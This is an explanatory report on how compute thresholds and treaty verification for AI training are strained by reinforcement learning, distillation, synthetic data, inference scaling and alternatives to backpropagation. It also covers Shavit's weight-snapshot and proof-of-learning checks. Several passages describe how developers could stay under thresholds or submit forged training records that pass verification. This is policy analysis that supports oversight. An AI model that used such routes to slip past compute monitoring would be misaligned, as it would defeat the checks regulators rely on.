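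Reinforcement learning's share of compute has also risen. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. Such growth cannot last, since a developer would need at least 250 times as much compute after a year. But reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute would match it after one tenfold increase, and Grok 4 seems to have reached that point by mid-2025.

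Some of the compute behind reward models, which grade a model's answers, also goes uncounted. To build one, a developer may have a model write millions of answers, then train the reward model on judgements of those answers. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such graders for their system's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU does not count the compute used to train a grader, although the compute used to run it should probably count under the Commission's general rule.

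### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case. The EU requires developers to count all the compute used to generate such text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, did not include this compute.

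The EU doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. This is reasonable for a developer who uses a dataset from the web, but as the guidelines are worded, a developer could also publish its own synthetic data and stop counting the compute used to generate it. Other techniques also fit the count badly. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used AI models to write whole practice environments, with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Nobody knows how much capability each FLOP used this way adds.

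Generating data is inference, and a developer can do it months in advance or on someone else's chips. The generated text used to train phi-4 came from GPT-4o, another company's model. An inspector who examined only the cluster that trained phi-4 would have missed a quarter of the budget.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". It can learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, which hold more information than the finished text. The developer uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce examples, and train the student. The EU exempts the compute used to train the teacher, which is normally the largest of the three amounts.

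DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute used to train its teacher. If that ratio held for today's largest models, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^26 FLOP into one that took 3 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio comes from a small language model of an earlier generation, so it may not carry over, but developers still use distillation. Meta made the small and medium versions of Llama 4 by distilling a much larger model called Behemoth.

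A generous reading of the Commission's guidelines may close part of this gap. They treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and they mention distillation as a technique that makes the boundaries hard to draw. A student might then share its teacher's legal status if the same company developed both, but this would not help where a company distils somebody else's model. Ord also points out that the EU's oversight begins only when a company puts a model on the European market, so a developer can keep a powerful teacher outside that oversight by not releasing it.

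A treaty that banned training above a limit would be less exposed to distillation, because it would apply to the teacher's training run whether or not anyone released the model. Teachers that already exist would still be a problem, because some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with those weights could use them to train students that stay under a much lower limit.

Distillation can also be repeated in a loop. Ord describes how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. The network suggested moves, and a search procedure looked many moves ahead to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's result without searching, and repeated the process every 25,000 games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A language model could be trained in a similar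 way. It would think at length about a problem and be trained to give the same answer immediately, and the improved model would then repeat the process.

As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company do this successfully with language models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a MIRI fellowship project, looked for signs of it in public data and found only favourable conditions. Developers are choosing smaller models that are cheaper to run, and the price of running one set of benchmarks to a given score has been falling about 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give 27-fold to 32,000-fold. An EU developer would have to count the compute in such a loop, but someone monitoring the chips would mostly see inference between short bursts of training.

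### More compute at inference

AlphaGo Zero also shows that training compute may be a poor guide to a system's capability in use. Without searching ahead, the trained network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a top professional. Search raised the rating to 5,185 with no change to the weights.

Language models can similarly use more inference to make up for less training. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task improves performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining, until the gains stop. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference. OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

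Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on published benchmark results. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but his token counts give about 14-fold. If each tenfold cut in training compute multiplies inference compute by r, a thousandfold cut multiplies it by r³, which is about 3,000 for r = 14 and 16,000 for r = 25. Ord's assumed factor of 10,000 falls between these, so it seems about right.

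A small model may not keep improving as it uses more tokens. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given inference budget. He also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Training compute therefore seems to matter most for the hardest tasks, the ones that worry governments.

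The data are limited, though. Most figures for the training compute of closed models are estimates by outsiders, and scores have generally been leveling off at larger token budgets over time. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and keeps the best. That may be the best method for someone who needs one good answer and can check it.

Higher compute requirements for inference limit some dangers more than others. If a model needs 100 times more compute per task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips, which slows mass deployment. But someone who wants help with a single task, such as making a chemical or biological weapon, can afford 100,000 times the normal amount of compute. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make stolen or published weights less valuable in general, but more dangerous in the hands of such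 a person.

The EU's training compute threshold, Biden's executive order and the UK's emerging code all leave out inference, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Yet inference reportedly takes about four times as much compute as training, a ratio quoted in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice does require developers of models above the threshold to consider how those models perform with plenty of inference, but developers of models below it have no such duty.

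### When does a training run end?

Compute thresholds are easiest to apply when a training run has a clear beginning and end. The developer plans the run, reserves the chips, trains the model and then freezes the weights. The EU's approach depends on this order. Since developers allocate compute in advance, the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP.

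Under continual learning, a deployed model would keep updating its weights, perhaps from conversations with users or the results of its own work, so there would be no final version to test. The Commission does not name continual learning, but its definition of a model is broad enough to cover it. A model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pretraining run, and any later development by the same company counts as part of the same model, even after release. A developer that starts below the threshold must therefore keep counting compute for as long as it trains the model.

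Adding up compute across training runs prevents a company from avoiding a threshold by splitting one big run into many small ones, but the total becomes harder to interpret. A modest model that learns for years will eventually cross the threshold, and a model that has already crossed it can keep improving without triggering anything new. The total also becomes hard to calculate. If a model learns from its conversations with customers, the compute that produced those conversations both served the customers and generated training data. If inference used four times as much compute as training, counting all of it would make the total five times the training compute alone.

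The problem is worse for a treaty that sets limits per run. Suppose a developer updates a model once a day, using 10^21 FLOP each time. A cluster of sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could do each update in about 17 hours at full speed, and each would be a tenth of the size that needs approval. After 100 days the updates would add up to 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit for post-training. Whether the developer has broken the rules depends on whether inspectors treat the updates as one run, and to do that they would have to know that all of them went into the same model.

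In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the most capable class of models. The European Commission said in 2025 that few modifications would be large enough to qualify and that the rule was mainly intended for the future.

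The one-third limit looks too high. R1-Zero's improvement from 10% to 71% took a fifth of the pretraining compute, so a second company that did the same to DeepSeek's base model would have stayed under the limit. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions had already changed what an open model could do with far less than a third. The rule also considers each modification separately, so two companies that each added 30% to the same model could both escape it.

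### Is a threshold still useful as a filter?

Critics doubted compute as a proxy for capability before most of these changes arrived. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds were shortsighted because they assume a stable relationship between training compute and capability, which she thought the evidence did not support. In Ansari's summary, she also argues that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that some of the danger comes from how people use a model after training.

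Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not by itself determine what a developer has to do. They would use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, which evaluations can then test for danger. Heim repeated the argument with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which describes the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends a procedure for updating it.

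Compute has practical advantages as a trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test, and an auditor can check it afterwards. The figures are also comparable across companies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), which proposes a "pause button", argues against using evaluations as the main trigger because tests find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

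The filter argument is weakest for dangerous models that stay below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Harmless models that cross it are a smaller problem, since their developers only do some extra paperwork before evaluations clear them. Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer inference all make it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed, and this year's Claude models show that a threshold can already miss some of the best systems. Ord still thinks thresholds are worth keeping, since the most capable models are likely to use a lot of both training and inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla's data support that expectation, but they cannot rule out a dangerous model well behind the leaders.

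Ord suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and adding a lower threshold of about 10^24 for models whose post-training prepares them for long reasoning, though he worries that this would make a simple rule less clear. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, but somebody has to notice the model first.

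Heim and Koessler's defence also applies to laws like the EU's, where exceeding the compute threshold leads to further checks. In the treaty drafts that ban training above a limit, exceeding it is itself the violation, and no later evaluation can correct a mistake. Their drafters can guard against dangerous small models only by setting the limit very low, as MIRI does. Rival governments also have fewer ways to detect dangerous models trained below the limit. The Commission can demand documents from a company and test its model, while a foreign inspector who has agreed to count chips may have no right to see the model.

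## Is there a working alternative to gradient-based training?

All the thresholds so far rely on capable models taking a lot of compute to train, but how much they take depends on the training method. If somebody found a replacement for gradient descent that needed far fewer FLOP, governments could keep lowering their limits and still miss dangerous models.

Supporters of alternatives to gradient-based training make three separate claims, that these methods can fine-tune an existing model, that they can pretrain a competitive model from scratch, and that they need far less compute. As of December 2026, there is good evidence for fine-tuning. Pretraining results exist only for very small models, and in those the alternatives used more compute than gradient training. However, there is a serious argument that a future method could need very little compute.

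### What does backpropagation compute?

A neural network is a stack of layers. Layer l multiplies the output a(l−1) of the layer below by its own weights W(l) to get z(l), then applies a simple nonlinear function φ to get its output a(l). Gradient-based training requires the gradient of the loss L with respect to all of these weights.

The obvious way to find the gradient is to move one weight up and then down, and run the network each time. With d weights this takes 2d runs for every training step, as Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, point out. Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, would need 140 billion runs. Backpropagation gets the whole gradient from one forward run and one backward pass. It starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus:

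δ(l) = φ′(z(l)) × W(l+1)ᵀ δ(l+1)

∂L/∂W(l) = δ(l) a(l−1)ᵀ

Here δ(l) is how much the loss would change if each number in z(l) changed, φ′ is the slope of φ, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Each layer's δ takes one matrix multiplication, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, however large the network is. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives this efficiency in deep networks as the main reason backpropagation has stayed dominant.

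Backpropagation also uses a lot of memory, because the chips must keep every layer's output until the backward pass reaches it. Chaubard and colleagues estimate that training OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights, takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with backpropagation and a standard optimiser, compared with 60 gigabytes to run it. Backpropagation cannot pass through an ordinary computer program, because the chain rule needs a slope at every step. Brains also do not seem to learn this way. Most research on alternatives tries to fix one of these problems, and few researchers set out to save FLOP.

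### Fine-tuning an existing model

Evolution strategies replace calculus with trial and error. The computer makes N copies of a model with weights θ and adds different random noise ε to all the weights of each copy. Every copy attempts the task and gets a score R. The computer then moves the original weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙ εₙ

Rₙ is the score of the copy with weights θ(t) + σεₙ, where σ sets the size of the noise. Zₙ is that score after subtracting the average of all N scores and dividing by their standard deviation, and α is the step size. The update moves the weights towards copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. On average, this follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, so evolution strategies estimate a gradient without computing one.

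Researchers long assumed that evolution strategies could not work for language models, because a random change to billions of weights is very unlikely to help. Earlier experiments had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks of a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned every weight of seven open models with up to eight billion weights, using a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared the results with those of two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, allowing each method the same number of scored answers.

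| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The comparison favoured reinforcement learning, since Qiu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each model but used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. But Countdown is a single narrow puzzle. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems and got more mixed results. GRPO improved the accuracy of a single answer more, while evolution strategies did better when a model could try 16 or 32 times and needed only one correct answer. After training on easier problems, GRPO left models worse than they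 started on this second measure in 15 of 18 comparisons. Someone who can check many attempts, such as a user looking for one working piece of code, might therefore prefer a model trained with evolution strategies.

Researchers also disagree about the side effects of evolution strategies. An earlier study found that the method moved the weights a long way and made models forget other skills. Ba and colleagues found that most of this movement had no effect on performance, and that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings. They attributed the earlier result to overfitting on small training sets.

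The largest fine-tuning run with evolution strategies in these studies used a model of 14 billion weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, gave each copy simplified noise that lets many copies share most of their arithmetic, making the method over a hundred times faster for large models. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 ones. If the GPUs were as fast as H100s, the run took at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a seventieth of the MIRI draft's limit on post-training.

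A related family, zeroth-order methods, needs only two runs of the model to estimate a direction. The computer adds a small random change εu to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

ĝ = u · [L(θ + εu) − L(θ − εu)] / 2ε

If the loss rises along u, the computer moves the weights the other way. MeZO, a 2023 version of this method, took 100,000 such steps to reach 91.4% accuracy with a 13-billion-weight model on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Chaubard and colleagues reached 94.5% in 70 steps by using many random directions per step and giving less weight to directions in which the loss curved sharply. They used slightly fewer model runs in total than MeZO, and their accuracy was 2.5 or 3.1 points above backpropagation's (the paper gives both figures). They also ran their method on OPT-30B. Judging film reviews is an easy task,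 though, so these results are little evidence of whether the method could teach a model to reason.

Developers may have reasons to adopt these methods even where they work no better than gradient-based training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the training signal depends on comparing a model's answer to a question with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Ordinary backpropagation cannot link the two because the model handles them as unrelated inputs. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they need only a score for the pair.

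### Improving a system without changing its weights

A developer can also keep the model's weights fixed and search for better programs around it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, evolves programs instead of weights. It uses a language model to propose changes to code, tests each result automatically, and stores the best versions as starting points for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method from 1969 needs 49. It also found a faster routine that cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

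The same loop can improve an AI agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project, let a coding agent rewrite its own tools and working procedures while the language model behind it stayed fixed. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. A regulator adding up the model's training compute would have seen no change.

Program search needs a task that a computer can score automatically, and it starts from a capable model already trained with gradients. So it supplements gradient-based training but doesn't replace it. It matters more for limits on how people use existing models, because all the compute it uses is for inference.

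### Pretraining a model from scratch

An untrained network is a much harder starting point. In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026) pretrained a language model of 355 million weights with a two-run method like MeZO. The loss stalled near 8.5, while backpropagation brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. A loss of 8.5 is equivalent to guessing the next token from about 4,900 equally likely ones, compared with about 20 at a loss of 3.0.

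The cause is the number of weights. When a model has many weights, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them, which would be 1 for a perfect match, averages about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights. For 355 million weights, that is 0.00004. Ma and colleagues measured the cosine during training and found that it followed the formula. When they fine-tuned only 790,000 weights of the same model, it was about twenty times larger.

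Averaging over more random directions improves the gradient estimate slowly. With q directions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/d), where d is the number of parameters. For a model with 350 million parameters, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.1 takes 3.5 million directions and seven million runs of the model. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient using as much compute as three runs.

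By this reasoning, fine-tuning billions of weights with a population of 30 shouldn't work either. Qiu and colleagues suggest that in a pretrained model only a few directions matter, so a random change is more likely to help. Ba and colleagues found some support for this. The gains came from a small share of the weight changes, and larger models needed smaller populations. If this explanation is right, evolution strategies are good at fine-tuning because gradient training has already produced a model in which only a few directions matter.

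Sarkar and colleagues got pretraining to work with a population of 1,048,576. Their model was tiny, with six layers of width 256, and predicted text one character at a time. It reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 3.58 for a network of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation. Large language models reach about one bit or less. The baseline was also weak, because it used plain gradient descent instead of the more effective optimisers that developers use. *EA4LLM* (2025) also applies evolution strategies to pretraining, by scoring each copy on the probability it gives to the correct next word, but neither paper produces a model that is close to competitive.

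Another group of methods keeps the gradient but stops it from travelling between layers. In the forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, each layer learns to react strongly to real data and weakly to fake data. The strength of the reaction is its "goodness" G, usually the sum of the squared outputs. For a real example x⁺ and a fake one x⁻, layer l has its own loss and follows its own gradient:

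L(l) = −log s(G(x⁺) − θ) − log s(θ − G(x⁻))

W(l) ← W(l) − η ∇L(l)

Here s is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and θ is now a cutoff that separates strong reactions from weak ones. No error signal comes from the layers above, so the computer never has to store their outputs.

The forward-forward algorithm works on small image tasks but falls behind on larger ones. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) was the first paper to train a network with it on ImageNet, a standard set of images in a thousand categories, and reached 51.6% accuracy. AlexNet, trained by backpropagation, reached about 60% in 2012. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) compared an improved version of forward-forward with a matched network trained by backpropagation. The forward-forward network trailed by 2.4 points on a test with ten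 categories and by 5.9 points on one with a hundred. On artificial data, forward-forward had instead pulled ahead as categories increased, so good results on toy problems are a poor guide to how well it scales.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) offers two explanations for the gap. First, all the layers learn at once, so each one learns from inputs that keep changing as the layers below it change. Second, the network's internal descriptions of different inputs become more alike in deeper layers, until extra layers add almost nothing. Backpropagation avoids this by sending each layer a distinct error signal for each example. Some of the paper's proofs hold only near the network's starting weights, but its experiments support the same conclusions. A method that gains little from extra layers also gains little from extra compute, which is a serious problem for building large models.

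Predictive coding, a theory of how the brain works, is closer to backpropagation. Each layer tries to predict the activity of the next, and the network has an "energy" that adds up the squared errors:

E = ½ Σ ‖a(l) − φ(W(l) a(l−1))‖²

For every example, the computer first adjusts the activities a(l) over many rounds until E stops falling, and then changes each layer's weights to reduce that layer's own error. Wu and colleagues note that the first stage can settle at a point where these local changes match the backpropagation gradient. But the repeated rounds take a lot of computation. Some implementations drop them, and then the method has the forward-forward algorithm's weaknesses. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks.

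Spiking networks go further in copying the brain. Their units send brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, and a connection can learn from timing alone. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the best-known rule, a connection gets stronger if the sending unit fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) when Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) when Δt < 0

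Δt is the time from the sender's pulse to the receiver's, τ sets how quickly the effect fades, and A₊ and A₋ set its size. The rule doesn't measure whether the network is getting better at a task, which probably explains why researchers usually train larger spiking networks by backpropagation, using a smooth curve in place of the sudden pulse. SpikeGPT, a 2023 spiking language model with up to 216 million weights, was trained this way. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, warn that FLOP thresholds do not fit spiking systems on specialised chips, but they report no training run that a threshold should have caught.

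### Does any existing method need less compute?

The best evidence that an alternative can save compute comes from fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model spends about two FLOP per weight on each token it writes. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then runs the answer through the model again and backpropagates, which takes another six. Evolution strategies skip this step, so each answer takes a quarter of the compute. To match total FLOP, Ba and colleagues compared 32 altered copies of the model with eight GRPO answers per question. On the Countdown puzzle, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many answers to equal reinforcement learning. Combined with the lower compute per answer, this implies a twentyfold saving on that puzzle. The saving isn't general, because GRPO still did better on single answers to Ba's mathematics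 problems when FLOP was equal. It also applies only to fine-tuning, which uses far less compute than pretraining.

From scratch, every alternative looks worse than backpropagation.

| Method | Largest or best-known demonstration from scratch | Compute cost against backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Six-layer character-level language model (Sarkar and colleagues) | About 180 times the GPU-hours |
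| Zeroth-order, two runs per step | Language model of 355 million weights (Ma and colleagues) | Never reached the same loss |
| Forward-forward | ImageNet classifier, 51.6% (Gong and colleagues) | Much more time and energy on small networks |
| Predictive coding | 128 layers on simple classification (*μPC*) | Extra rounds of adjustment for every example |
| Spike timing alone | No large language model | No comparison at scale |

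*Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that the forward-forward algorithm could match backpropagation's accuracy on small networks but took far longer to reach it. Even the promised memory saving is doubtful. On an ordinary eight-gigabyte graphics card, Chen's version used 7.9 gigabytes, while backpropagation used 4.2 and was faster.

These methods may enter large-scale training as a supplement to backpropagation. Ma and colleagues computed the gradient with ordinary backpropagation and used random changes only to estimate how sharply the loss curves in each direction, which determines how far the optimiser moves each weight. This cut the time a model of 770 million weights took to reach its target loss from 7.5 hours to 3.9. The method adds 1,024 forward runs per step, which could be done on chips that normally serve users and are often idle. The shorter run uses more FLOP in total, and part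 of it is only inference.

### Could a brain-like method need very little?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, instead makes an argument about a method that nobody has found yet, so no experiment with today's alternatives can confirm or refute it.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a fairly simple learning algorithm like the brain's will produce superintelligence, and that large language models will not. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts and with one lifetime of experience. Byrnes thinks that most of the brain, including the whole cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns with a fairly uniform algorithm. He argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, too little to store what an adult knows. If it is simple, researchers could discover it, and it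 should run on modest hardware.

His view of the hardware draws on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy. One of Carlsmith's methods was to count the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith checked this against the compute that engineers need to imitate parts of the brain such as the retina, and against the most computation that the brain's energy supply could physically support. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of one H100, is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

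Byrnes gave a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He thought there was a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming people had already found the algorithm and spent a few years making it efficient.

Carlsmith's figures are speeds. The table converts them to the total compute a learner would use over thirty years and compares those totals with the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

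| Speed of a brain-like system | FLOP in 30 years of learning | Time on 16 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | About 10^22, where the MIRI draft starts monitoring | One week |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | About 10^24, the MIRI draft's ban | Nearly two years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | About 10^26, California's threshold | About 190 years |

At the low end of Carlsmith's range, a small company could train such a system in a week on hardware that no draft treaty would subject to inspection. At the high end, the run would be as large as today's biggest and would still exceed the existing thresholds. So even if Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm exists and researchers can find it, its effect on verification depends on how much compute it needs.

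There are reasons to doubt the lower figures. Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to match the brain given the right software, and said that creating that software might be very hard. Finding it could take many large experiments, although Barnett found that about half of recent algorithmic advances needed little compute, which weakens this objection.

A thirty-year total also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating that process would take about 10^41 FLOP, far beyond any computer. Byrnes's point about the genome partly answers this, because evolution can have passed on only a small amount of information, which researchers might work out by studying the brain, though even a small amount of information can be very hard to discover.

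Memory and time are further problems. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, and sixteen H100s have 1.3 terabytes in total. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes, so Byrnes must be assuming a good program could work without storing most of that detail. The table also assumes sixteen chips can get through a lifetime of learning faster than a person does. That requires either a system that learns much faster than real time or many copies that can pool what they learn, and nobody knows whether a brain-like method would allow either.

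Brain-inspired methods have fallen behind backpropagation as tasks and networks grew, which also counts against the argument. Byrnes can correctly reply that none of them is the brain's algorithm, but then the case rests on the brain's existence and not on any progress towards copying it. Meanwhile, gradient-trained models have been improving quickly, which makes a new method less likely to be the first to produce very capable AI. A low-compute method is still possible, and AI systems that can do research might find one sooner than people would.

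Byrnes also thinks a brain-like system could go from unimpressive to superhuman after only a little more research, because most of the difficulty lies in finding the core algorithm. Gradient-trained language models took years to go from curiosities to useful products, which gave governments time to write the first thresholds. If Byrnes is right, governments would have much less time to replace those thresholds.

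## Which checks recognise only gradient training?

A new training method would also undermine some of the proposed checks on what a chip has been doing, because several look for traces that gradient training leaves in memory, power use or network traffic. In a survey for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered which verification methods would survive a change in how developers build AI. They judged workload classification, limits on the bandwidth between chips, inference-only chips and some designs for monitoring devices beside the chip to be specific to today's approach of pretraining large Transformer language models. They expected partial rerunning of declared work to remain relevant, though its details would have to change. In Shavit's version, those details are tied closely to gradient steps.

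### Weight snapshots

Shavit's scheme starts with firmware that saves snapshots of a chip's weights at random moments. The firmware pauses the chip, copies the weights from its memory into ordinary storage, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The firmware stores the hash where nothing else can overwrite it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The developer keeps the weights, and if an inspector later asks about a hash, the developer must produce the weights that match it. The snapshots must come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could replace the real weights just before each one.

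The snapshot requires only that a model's weights sit in the chip's memory, however they got their values. The weights are also in memory during inference, which Shavit suggests checking in a similar way. From one snapshot to the next, the hash should stay the same on a chip that serves one finished model and change on a chip in a training run. A series of snapshots could therefore show that somebody is changing the weights, whatever the method.

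The firmware must first find the weights, which different programs store in different places. Shavit proposes saving the program alongside the weights, so that the verifier can work out the layout afterwards. It is harder to distinguish training from other heavy computations that accelerators run, such as climate models. He found no straightforward way for firmware to do this, and would exempt some chips until somebody finds one. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner lets the verifier monitor.

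### Proof of learning

A verifier with only one chip's share of the weights cannot work out how long the run lasted or what data it used. To do that, it needs the developer's record of the run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. The transcript contains the run's settings, including the random seed that produced the starting weights, and the training data in the order the run used them. It also contains checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved every k steps (W₀, W_k, W_2k and so on).

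This record almost completely determines the run. Given the current weights, the next batch of data and the settings, a gradient step leads to one new set of weights, apart from small numerical differences between chips. A different run would almost certainly not arrive at the same weights by chance, because there are so many possible end points. Shavit puts the number far above 2^1,000,000 for a single chip's share of the weights, even with each weight rounded to one bit. If the record leads to the weights behind the hash, it is therefore probably the true record. Shavit considers this plausible but does not prove it.

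Repeating the whole run would cost as much compute as the original. Instead, the verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair it loads W_i, repeats the k recorded steps with the recorded data, and gets its own result, W′_(i+k). It accepts the segment if

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖₂ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance between the developer's checkpoint and the verifier's. Hardware noise keeps this distance above zero even for an honest developer, and the distance tends to grow with k. The tolerance ε has to be large enough for honest runs to pass, but a larger ε also makes it easier for a false record to pass.

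Hengrui Jia and others introduced this method, proof of learning, in 2021 to help developers prove that a model was theirs. Checking segments at random works well when much of the record is false. If a tenth of the segments are false, 22 checks will find at least one with 90% probability. If only one of 1,000 segments is false, the verifier has to repeat 900 of them for the same probability, so the choice of segments matters. Jia's paper proposed a rule of thumb for choosing them, and later papers demonstrated false records that passed the check.

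Forged training records are harder to guard against in arms control than in model theft, because a thief has only the finished weights, while a developer hiding a violation has the true record to work from. A state might also be willing to use twice the original compute to produce a convincing false record. Shavit therefore defines a stricter goal, called proof of training transcript. A solution must accept true records with high probability and require little compute from the verifier, and getting a false record accepted reliably must take a great deal of compute. He left the problem open, and two years later Baker and colleagues still listed tests for faked code and data among the research challenges.

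The developer must submit its training record without knowing which tests the verifier will use, and the verifier can keep some of them secret, as the IAEA does. Shavit would also make developers generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. That rule suits pretraining, but fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so a verifier would need that model's record too.

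Shavit's most promising defence makes the developer commit to its data and settings in advance. The chip stores a hash of them before training begins. At that point the developer cannot know which weights a later snapshot will capture, so it cannot tailor the record to fit them.

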